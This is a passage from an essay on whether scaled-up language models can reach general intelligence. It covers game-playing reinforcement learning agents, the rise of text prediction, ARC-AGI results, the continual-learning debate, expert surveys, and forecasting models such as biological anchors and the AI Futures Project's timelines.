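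The reply is also weak against the argument about forgetting. People forget a great deal, but they can learn a new profession without losing their native language. Skalse claimed that LLMs could not keep adding lasting knowledge in this way, and how far present systems have overcome that is an engineering question. After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he still reasoned normally and scored well on intelligence tests. Reasoning evidently doesn't require that kind of memory from moment to moment. But Molaison could not have learned most new jobs, so he would not have met a definition of general intelligence that includes learning as well as performing.

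People show that a physical learning system can be generally intelligent, and the ferret experiments and the size of the genome make it more believable that much of this ability comes from general learning. This supports the existence claim, provided that the brain's way of learning is close enough to deep learning. But even when the human counterexample defeats an objection, it doesn't show that transformers will succeed. People have a cortex, a memory system, innate rewards, a body and decades of experience, and one example can't show which of these a machine would also need.

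## The record of systems actually built

The leading AI laboratories have already changed their favoured method once. Between about 2013 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI expected general agents to come mainly from reinforcement learning in games and simulations. Their agents beat world champions, but the systems that now come closest to general intelligence developed from work on text prediction, which was then one line of research among many.

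### Agents that learned from games

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A convolutional network estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, training pushed the estimate in this direction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards, and η is the step size. Suppose the network estimates a move's value at 2, the agent scores a point, and the best estimate in the new situation is 3. With γ = 0.9, the move now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so training raises the estimate part of the way from 2 to 3.7. This is called temporal-difference learning. In 2015 DeepMind reported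 that one architecture with one group of settings had reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points.

AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its network proposes moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses this output to look ahead and usually finds better moves. Training then adjusts the network towards those moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

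In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at *Dota 2*, a team game in which players make thousands of decisions with incomplete information. It used a greatly scaled-up version of an ordinary algorithm, although many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had thought that such long games would need fundamentally new ones. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate recordings of human games, ranked above 99.8% of active players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

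The Atari and chess agents used convolutional networks, OpenAI Five used one large LSTM, and AlphaStar combined a transformer with an LSTM. Scaled-up learning therefore worked with several architectures, much as Amodei's hypothesis would predict.

But the agents' skills didn't transfer. DeepMind trained a new network for each Atari game, and AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious tested an agent that had learned *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. When they moved the paddle slightly up the screen, the agent played much worse. OpenAI researchers later built a platform game that could generate any number of levels. Even after training on 16,000 levels, their agents did better on those than on new ones. OpenAI Five had the equivalent of about 45,000 years of practice, yet it could play only 17 of the more than 100 characters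 in *Dota 2*.

The laboratories did try to train broader agents. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than 1,000 games and web tasks. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained on many of them would learn the next one quickly, but it later abandoned the project. DeepMind had more success in 2021. Its agents practised about 700,000 simple games in one simulated world and could then cope with new games of the same kind. This result suggests that transfer depended partly on the variety of the training data. But the simulated world contained no books or conversations, so an agent could not learn about law or medicine there.

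### How text prediction overtook them

OpenAI was also training transformers to predict text. GPT-2 (February 2019) had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and add two-digit numbers with the same weights, given a few examples of each task in its prompt. Text touches on nearly every subject people work on, and a model learning to predict it gets feedback at every token, whereas an Atari agent gets only the score of one game.

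More computation doesn't fully explain why text prediction overtook games. OpenAI put OpenAI Five's computation at about 800 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. Outside estimates for GPT-2, released two months before OpenAI Five's *Dota 2* victory, are roughly 30 or 40 times lower. GPT-3 later used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, but by then OpenAI had strong evidence that bigger language models became more broadly useful, which nobody had for bigger game agents.

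A forecaster in 2019 could have expected reinforcement learning in games to lead to general intelligence, making the same mistake as one in the 1980s who expected hidden Markov models to solve speech recognition. Scaled-up learning did keep succeeding, and OpenAI Five had just provided striking evidence for it, but reinforcement learning in games was the wrong method, or at least an incomplete one. Neither case shows that today's favoured method will also be displaced.

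Reinforcement learning later returned as a stage in training language models. In 2022 OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters preferred the answers of one with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. Developers then turned to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple version of this. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm calculates

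Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and raises the probability of answers with positive A while lowering that of the others. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing.

This is why, as Patel argued to Sutton, it helps to start with a model that already gets some answers right. A network that picked 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, and reinforcement learning alone raised the share of problems it solved in a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The publication Transformer credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent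 progress in reasoning, programming and computer use, but adds that models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining. So the laboratories that bet on reinforcement learning were right that it is powerful, but wrong about how early in training it could start.

### What a strong model consists of in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how their best models work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, wrote that it looked impressive but complained that outsiders knew little about how it worked (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, describe their designs in much more detail.

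Many of these models replace part of each layer with a mixture of experts. The layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token x. Only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), over the chosen experts i

where Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. In DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1-Zero, a typical layer has 256 such experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that always runs. The whole model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, or about 5.5%. It can therefore store far more than a conventional model that needs the same computation.

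Attention has changed too. Some models let each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Others, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, are hybrids that replace many attention layers with recurrent ones. Kimi Linear has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and its developers reported that this cuts the memory needed for earlier tokens by up to 75%. Developers had trained hybrids on as many as 36 trillion tokens by the time Merrill and colleagues wrote about Olmo Hybrid, but there was still no consensus on whether the benefits justified the cost and risk of switching.

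A working system also includes more than the trained network. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built around the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to solve visual puzzles. Several agents separately write and test programs that might solve the puzzle, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 helper agents at once.

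| | GPT-3 in 2020 | Strong open-weight systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | All | Often a few per cent |
| Attention | In every layer | In every layer, or in about one layer in four |
| Training after text prediction | None | Reinforcement learning on human ratings and checkable tasks |
| Working on an answer | Writes it directly | Reasons at length, runs code, keeps files, may direct other agents |
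| Weights during use | Fixed | Usually fixed |

The claim that "scaled-up language models will reach general intelligence" means something different now from what it meant in 2020, because the architecture, the objective and the surrounding software have all changed. If a system from the right-hand column reached general intelligence, that would be weak evidence that a giant GPT-3 could have done so. Someone who holds the original claim can reply that the changes were incremental and that developers found them quickly. That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, which has proved very adaptable, but not of the original claim, which was about a method.

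### Predictions of what language models could not do

In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no machine, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text alone what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 answered questions of this kind easily. LeCun had assumed that nobody writes such obvious facts down, but a model can infer many of them from text about other things.

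Many later tests were meant to stay difficult for years. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools make the comparison uneven, but they can't plausibly account for most of the gain, because specialists chose questions that were hard to look up.

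Another common objection was that LLMs can answer exam questions but lose track during long tasks. The evaluator METR tests this by estimating a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most employers need much higher reliability than 50%, and much of people's work has no checkable answer. But it is now very hard to defend the claim that these systems cannot sustain a long chain of work.

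Some critics argue instead that LLMs only recombine what they have read. In an interview with Transformer, Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compared them to a net that gets denser with more data and weights but always has small holes. He thinks fixed weights keep an LLM from generating truly new ideas on its own. His company, which combines LLMs with symbolic reasoning, presented a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing as an early success, but the journalist and her editor got a similar design from an ordinary LLM.

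Mathematics provides a better test of Cao's claim, because nobody can copy the solution to an open problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results in the previous six months, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025. Lucky counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

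If "truly new" covers proofs that generations of mathematicians failed to find, Cao's claim is wrong about current systems. He could reserve the phrase for new concepts or new fields, but then he would need a way to recognise one in advance. The results still don't establish the method claim, because mathematical problems are stated precisely and proofs can be checked, which suits reinforcement learning very well. The failed predictions mainly show that people have been poor at inferring permanent limits from the faults of current models.

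### ARC-AGI and François Chollet

François Chollet made the most systematic attempt to measure what LLMs lack. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that require very little knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a model could have many memorised skills but little intelligence.

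ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Its score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need on their first attempt. The table gives some leading results over time. The ARC-AGI-3 rows show results obtained with the foundation's standard software.

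| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
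| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The early results partly support Chollet. Four years of larger models and more text raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 by only five percentage points. The score jumped with o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length and which used a lot of computation on each puzzle. Scaling up the 2020 method would probably not have solved these puzzles, but a descendant of GPT-3 did solve them.

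Much of the later progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from software around the model. The standard test software lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, after the software was set to keep the model's earlier reasoning and summarise it when it grew too long. The same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Some of that gain came from rerunning games with scores under 80 and keeping the better result, but the model's weights were the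 same throughout.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its notes described the games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. Marcus, who has long argued for symbolic world models, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", though he doubts that the ability will hold up in open-ended tasks. Software restrictions on what LLMs could remember accounted for a good part of a low score that had looked like a deep limit on the LLMs themselves.

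Chollet has not concluded that LLMs are enough for AGI. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (January 2026) argued that models could reason well only where their training had given them enough relevant knowledge. His foundation, ARC Prize (2025), had just written that AGI still needed new ideas. Four teams have since passed the 85% score required for the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test invention, with tasks that need new ideas, not only the application of known ones.

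Chollet never claimed that solving one of his tests would amount to AGI, so introducing new ones doesn't move the goalposts. The foundation describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap to AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The series is weak as evidence because its designers choose tasks that current models fail. A low score at launch is therefore almost guaranteed, and it can't show whether the failure is due to the architecture or will disappear within nine months.

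### Whether a model with fixed weights can keep learning

The objection that has held up best is that AI systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Amodei replied that the problem might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

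Byrnes (2026) gives the most careful version of the objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. His examples of real continual learning include the older game-playing systems DQN and AlphaZero. They started with random weights and changed them over millions of steps, building new skills on earlier ones, with no expert to copy. A person does something similar over a 20-year career. Byrnes thinks people who want to solve continual learning with longer prompts or better notes confuse keeping track of information with building new knowledge.

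Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a transformer trained to predict every move a DQN makes as it learns *Breakout* from scratch. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Solomonoff's ideal learner could go on improving as the DQN would have, because the DQN's learning algorithm is one of the programs it considers. But the transformer can only search among functions that a network with fixed weights computes, and to keep improving in the same way it would have to reproduce, in its temporary activations, millions of changes to the DQN's weights. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it, and that anyone who does so is no longer just imitating.

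A rough calculation helps explain why he isn't impressed by chain of thought. Transformers that write intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, including the DQN's training. But a DQN has about 1.7 million weights, and writing each one as one token after each of a million updates would take 1.7 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the text on which Olmo 3 trained. This doesn't rule out a transformer that learns more efficiently, and several commenters replied that an approximate learner would be enough.

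Byrnes blamed imitation, but one commenter thought the obstacle was the architecture. A transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D successive learning steps in one pass, however long its context is, while a network with a suitable recurrent state could keep going. On this view hybrids might do better, which would seriously weaken the indifference claim. But nobody has shown that the recurrent layers in current hybrids learn in this way, and their state is tiny compared with a model's weights.

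Another commenter cited a paper in which researchers trained a model to imitate another agent's learning history on a simulated control task. The model then seemed to learn quite different control tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes answered that the model may only have picked up good strategies from the later part of that history. He proposed cutting the history off before the original agent had finished learning and checking whether the model improves beyond anything it saw. The commenter first thought one graph showed such improvement but later admitted misreading it. Byrnes's experiment seems to be the right one, and a clear success would refute the strong form of his argument.

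Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It tried short series of actions, wrote down the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out, and saved useful scripts in files. So a system with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. Byrnes could accept this, because the games combine ideas the model already has, such as objects, keys and movement. He similarly argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do a day's programming task by recombining familiar pieces, without learning anything new.

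Byrnes illustrates what notes can't do by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who has a database of facts from 1,000 modern textbooks and has to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man would first need years to understand what a laser is. Byrnes expects an LLM to be just as unable to use a textbook from a science that did not exist when it was trained. The recent proofs in mathematics are some evidence against this view, since many mathematicians expected problems such as the Riemann hypothesis to require new ideas. But solving a problem in an established field is different from spending decades building a new one. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces *ImprintBench*, which tests part of what building a field requires by checking whether a model can combine new facts with old knowledge and drop outdated beliefs.

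The simplest reply to Byrnes is that developers can change the weights. A model could learn something from a document in its prompt, generate examples that use it, and train on them. In February 2026 Sakana AI published a method in which a second network reads a document and almost instantly produces a small set of weight changes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods may be closer to working at scale than most people assume. The usual worry is that new training damages old skills, but according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a network that seems to have forgotten a task can often recover it after retraining only its last layers. The essay also describes the opposite problem, in which early training makes a network worse at learning later tasks.

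Byrnes doesn't deny that an LLM with a weight-updating procedure would be a real continual learner. He says his post leaves open whether one could work well, though he doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. His argument is therefore a good one against a model that learns by imitation and then stays frozen, but it applies much less to LLMs whose developers keep changing the method. A company that retrains its models every few months on what earlier versions got wrong already has a slow form of continual learning, with the developers as part of the process.

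### Unequal investment

The lead of LLMs over everything else is a poor measure of how good the alternatives are, because nearly all the large budgets since about 2020 have gone to LLMs. In an example with invented figures, a rival method needs only a third as much computation as an LLM to reach the same loss, but its developers have a thousandth of the budget. This is equivalent to using the LLM's method with 333 times less computation. If reducible loss falls as computation to the power −1/6, the rival's will be 333^(1/6), or about 2.6, times as high, so the better method will look much worse. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by giving each architecture the same budget, as in the comparison of LSTMs with transformers, but nobody has run one at the scale of a leading commercial model.

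Transformers have an advantage in more than money, because chips, software libraries, training recipes and researchers' skills have all adapted to them. In a 2024 interview, Chollet complained that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark repeated in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He argued that leading laboratories had stopped publishing and that LLMs had drawn attention away from everything else. His estimate of the delay is a guess, since nobody can observe the research that would have happened otherwise.

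A few cheap systems give some indication of what neglected approaches can do. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver they built for ARC-AGI-2 with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, and it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. In 2026, a neural network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69%. Frieder's system, with a model about 2,300 times as large, scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. The small systems did remarkably well for their size, but they were built for one kind of puzzle, so they are weak evidence about general intelligence.

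Investment only partly explains the success of LLMs. In early 2019, reinforcement learning in games had more prestige and larger training runs than text prediction, but text prediction overtook it anyway. Investors and laboratories moved to LLMs largely because the early models kept improving. Still, a method needs enough money to produce its first convincing result. GPT-2 did so for a modest sum, while an agent that learns from years of acting in the physical world might show very little until somebody has spent a great deal. New companies have only recently raised the money to try such alternatives.

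The confound matters less for forecasting which method will reach general intelligence first. The approach with most of the money, chips and researchers has a good chance of getting there first if it can get there at all, and LLM developers have repeatedly adopted ideas from rival approaches, including reinforcement learning and recurrence. But the claim that other architectures could not have reached the same point needs evidence from alternatives that had a comparable chance, and there is almost no such evidence.

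## Expert judgement and forecasting models

Because there have been so few fair tests of alternatives to current methods, many people rely on expert opinion or on models that extrapolate trends to estimate when general intelligence will arrive. Experts disagree about whether current methods are enough, and most of the models include an answer as an assumption, with no argument for it.

### The AAAI survey

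Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, published in AAAI's March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people, and those with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

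The wording is also vague and sets no date. "Current AI approaches" could mean a transformer trained on text, or everything laboratories were doing in early 2025, including reinforcement learning. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced the phrase with "large language models", which is narrower. "Scaling up" seems to exclude even small changes of method, so someone who expected AGI by 2030 from an LLM with a new kind of memory could have answered "very unlikely".

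Respondents' backgrounds probably influenced the answer. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, such as logic and explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. It is unclear how they would classify a 2026 system in which an LLM writes the rules of a game as a program and then plans with it. The Decoder summarised the report's more specific doubts, which were that current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continually and lack people's memory for particular events.

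Researchers' forecasts from about the same time have turned out much too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Todd also compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

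This is a good reason to distrust academics' judgement of how fast AI will progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their answer about scaling, because much of the progress came from changes to the method. A researcher who said in early 2025 that scaling alone would fail and a company leader who said that progress would be very fast could both have been right.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests many of them take rapid progress seriously, but people can worry about current methods without thinking they lead to AGI. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), Stanford's AI100 project, which publishes an expert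 assessment of AI every five years, concluded the same month that scaling was hitting limits. This is a panel's judgement, not a poll. Scaling can also hit limits of money, power or data, which would not show that the architecture is at fault.

### What leading researchers expect

Yann LeCun said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. He has since left Meta and started AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that predict how a situation will change. In 2022 he proposed a design called a joint embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers s(x), and turns the later scene y into s(y). A second network, g, predicts the later list from the earlier one and the action a taken in between. Training reduces the error

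‖ s(y) − g(s(x), a) ‖²

LeCun proposes predicting s(y) instead of y because much of the world is unpredictable in detail. A model that has to predict every pixel of a windy street wastes computation on individual leaves, which an encoder can omit. But the error would also be zero if the encoder gave every scene the same numbers, so training has to include something that keeps the numbers varied. Once trained, the system can compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one.

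LeCun's group at Meta built versions of this design out of transformers. His disagreement with the LLM companies, like Sutton's, is mostly about the objective and the data rather than the architecture. He is also hard to place on a scale from optimist to sceptic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the same 2022 paper by LeCun both for the view that targeted innovations will bridge the gap to general intelligence and for the view that current systems lack fundamental capacities.

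David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience. In a 2025 essay, he and Sutton argued that agents that only imitate people inherit their mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain nature through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Instead, they proposed using rewards that come from the world, such as heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. This is a good argument against pure imitation, but the leading LLMs no longer rely on it, and the mathematical results of 2026 went well beyond what people had written. The argument is stronger for subjects where answers can only be checked by slow experiments.

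Ilya Sutskever was one of the main advocates of scaling at OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but will probably have a less successful career than one who did well after 100 hours. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published almost nothing about its method, so outsiders can't judge whether it has a remedy.

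Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has estimated about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed for general intelligence. Amodei thinks continued scaling will probably be enough. In an October 2024 essay he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in February 2026 he still expected it within a few years.

All five have a financial interest in their own view. Anthropic sells LLMs and needs investors to pay for larger ones. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Safe Superintelligence could hardly raise money if investors believed that the large laboratories already had the right method. Google DeepMind sells LLMs but also funds much other research, so an estimate of 50% fits its business. But people also start companies because of what they already believe, as Sutskever and Silver probably did. Their financial interests are therefore a reason to give their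 confidence less weight, but a much weaker reason to ignore their arguments.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a quantitative forecast that was the most influential for several years. She estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation this would require.

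The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, then over a billion seconds, or 32 years, it does

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The largest anchor is all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors since neurons evolved, which she put at around 10⁴¹. Most of her probability went to anchors in between. These assume a neural network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimate the cost of training it from

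(operations per second) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples)

The middle term depends on how long the network must run before it gets useful feedback on its performance. Training takes about 30 million times less compute if that feedback comes every second than if it comes once a year. Cotra then projected how fast hardware, budgets and algorithms would improve, and got a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

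The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, mostly because they assume different learning efficiencies. The lifetime anchor assumes a system that learns as efficiently as a child, while the evolution anchor assumes that developers may have to repeat evolution's search. A forecaster who weights the anchors is therefore judging the quality of the learning method, although the result is expressed as an amount of computation.

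Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized this approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that the computation a brain uses doesn't determine how much an artificial system needs, because the two would use it very differently. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers would draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from methods that nobody had yet invented, so he saw no point in calculating how much computation it would need with the methods of 2020. Hans Moravec had used a similar approach in 1988 to forecast that computers would match the brain by about 2010.

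Cotra's report had already answered part of this. It estimated how much computation training would take with the ideas of 2020, then assumed that better algorithms would halve that amount every two or three years, up to a limit. She also assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being too low. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he used the anchors to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. If even a clumsy method would succeed with enough computation, the date when that much becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, since a better method would only make general intelligence arrive sooner.

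That is a reasonable defence, but it depends on the clumsy method working eventually. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 could not do most of what a 32-year-old can. This would not have surprised Cotra, who gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, but it confirms Yudkowsky's point that brain-scale computation isn't enough without a suitable method.

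### Effective compute

Later models usually treat new ideas as if they were extra computation. They define

effective compute = C × M

where C is the computation that a laboratory actually uses and M is the compute multiplier of its method over some reference method. If C quadruples in a year and M triples, effective compute grows 12-fold. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires and works out when the trend will reach that level.

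A model with a single M works well if each new idea gives the same multiplicative gain at every scale. The experiments on LSTMs and transformers suggest that some of the most important ideas don't. Suppose that a new method has no advantage at 10²² operations, but its advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase after that. Tests at 10²² operations will show no gain, while tests at 10²⁶ will show a fourfold gain. Both results are correct, but a single M can't represent them both.

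A second error follows from the first. If part of the growth in M comes from laboratories running the same ideas at a larger scale, growth in M will slow whenever growth in C does. A model that projects the two separately will predict that algorithms keep improving at the old rate once funding for further scaling runs out.

Effective compute also assumes that the reference method could reach the milestone at all. Suppose its error on the relevant tasks follows e₀ + A · C^(−α). To reach a target error e*, it needs

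C = (A / (e* − e₀))^(1/α)

The compute required rises steeply as the target approaches the floor e₀. If the target is at or below the floor, no amount of compute is enough. A new method that could reach such a target would be infinitely more compute-efficient than the old one, and no trend in M could predict its arrival. A forecaster who places AGI at some finite amount of effective compute is assuming that the reference method would get there with enough scale.

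### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known current model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its first main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the original version of the model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder. They acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in that approach. It is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does.

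The required task length has a large effect on the forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, with 80% reliability, because a new Claude model had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At the new rate, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone about six months closer. These and other changes moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter.

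By August, the group preferred a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. The method measures how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extends the trend. In an invented example, if uplift is now 2 and the milestone requires 9, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings. The advantage of this method is that uplift is close to what the forecast is about.

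The newest forecast, from November, has much shorter timelines. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

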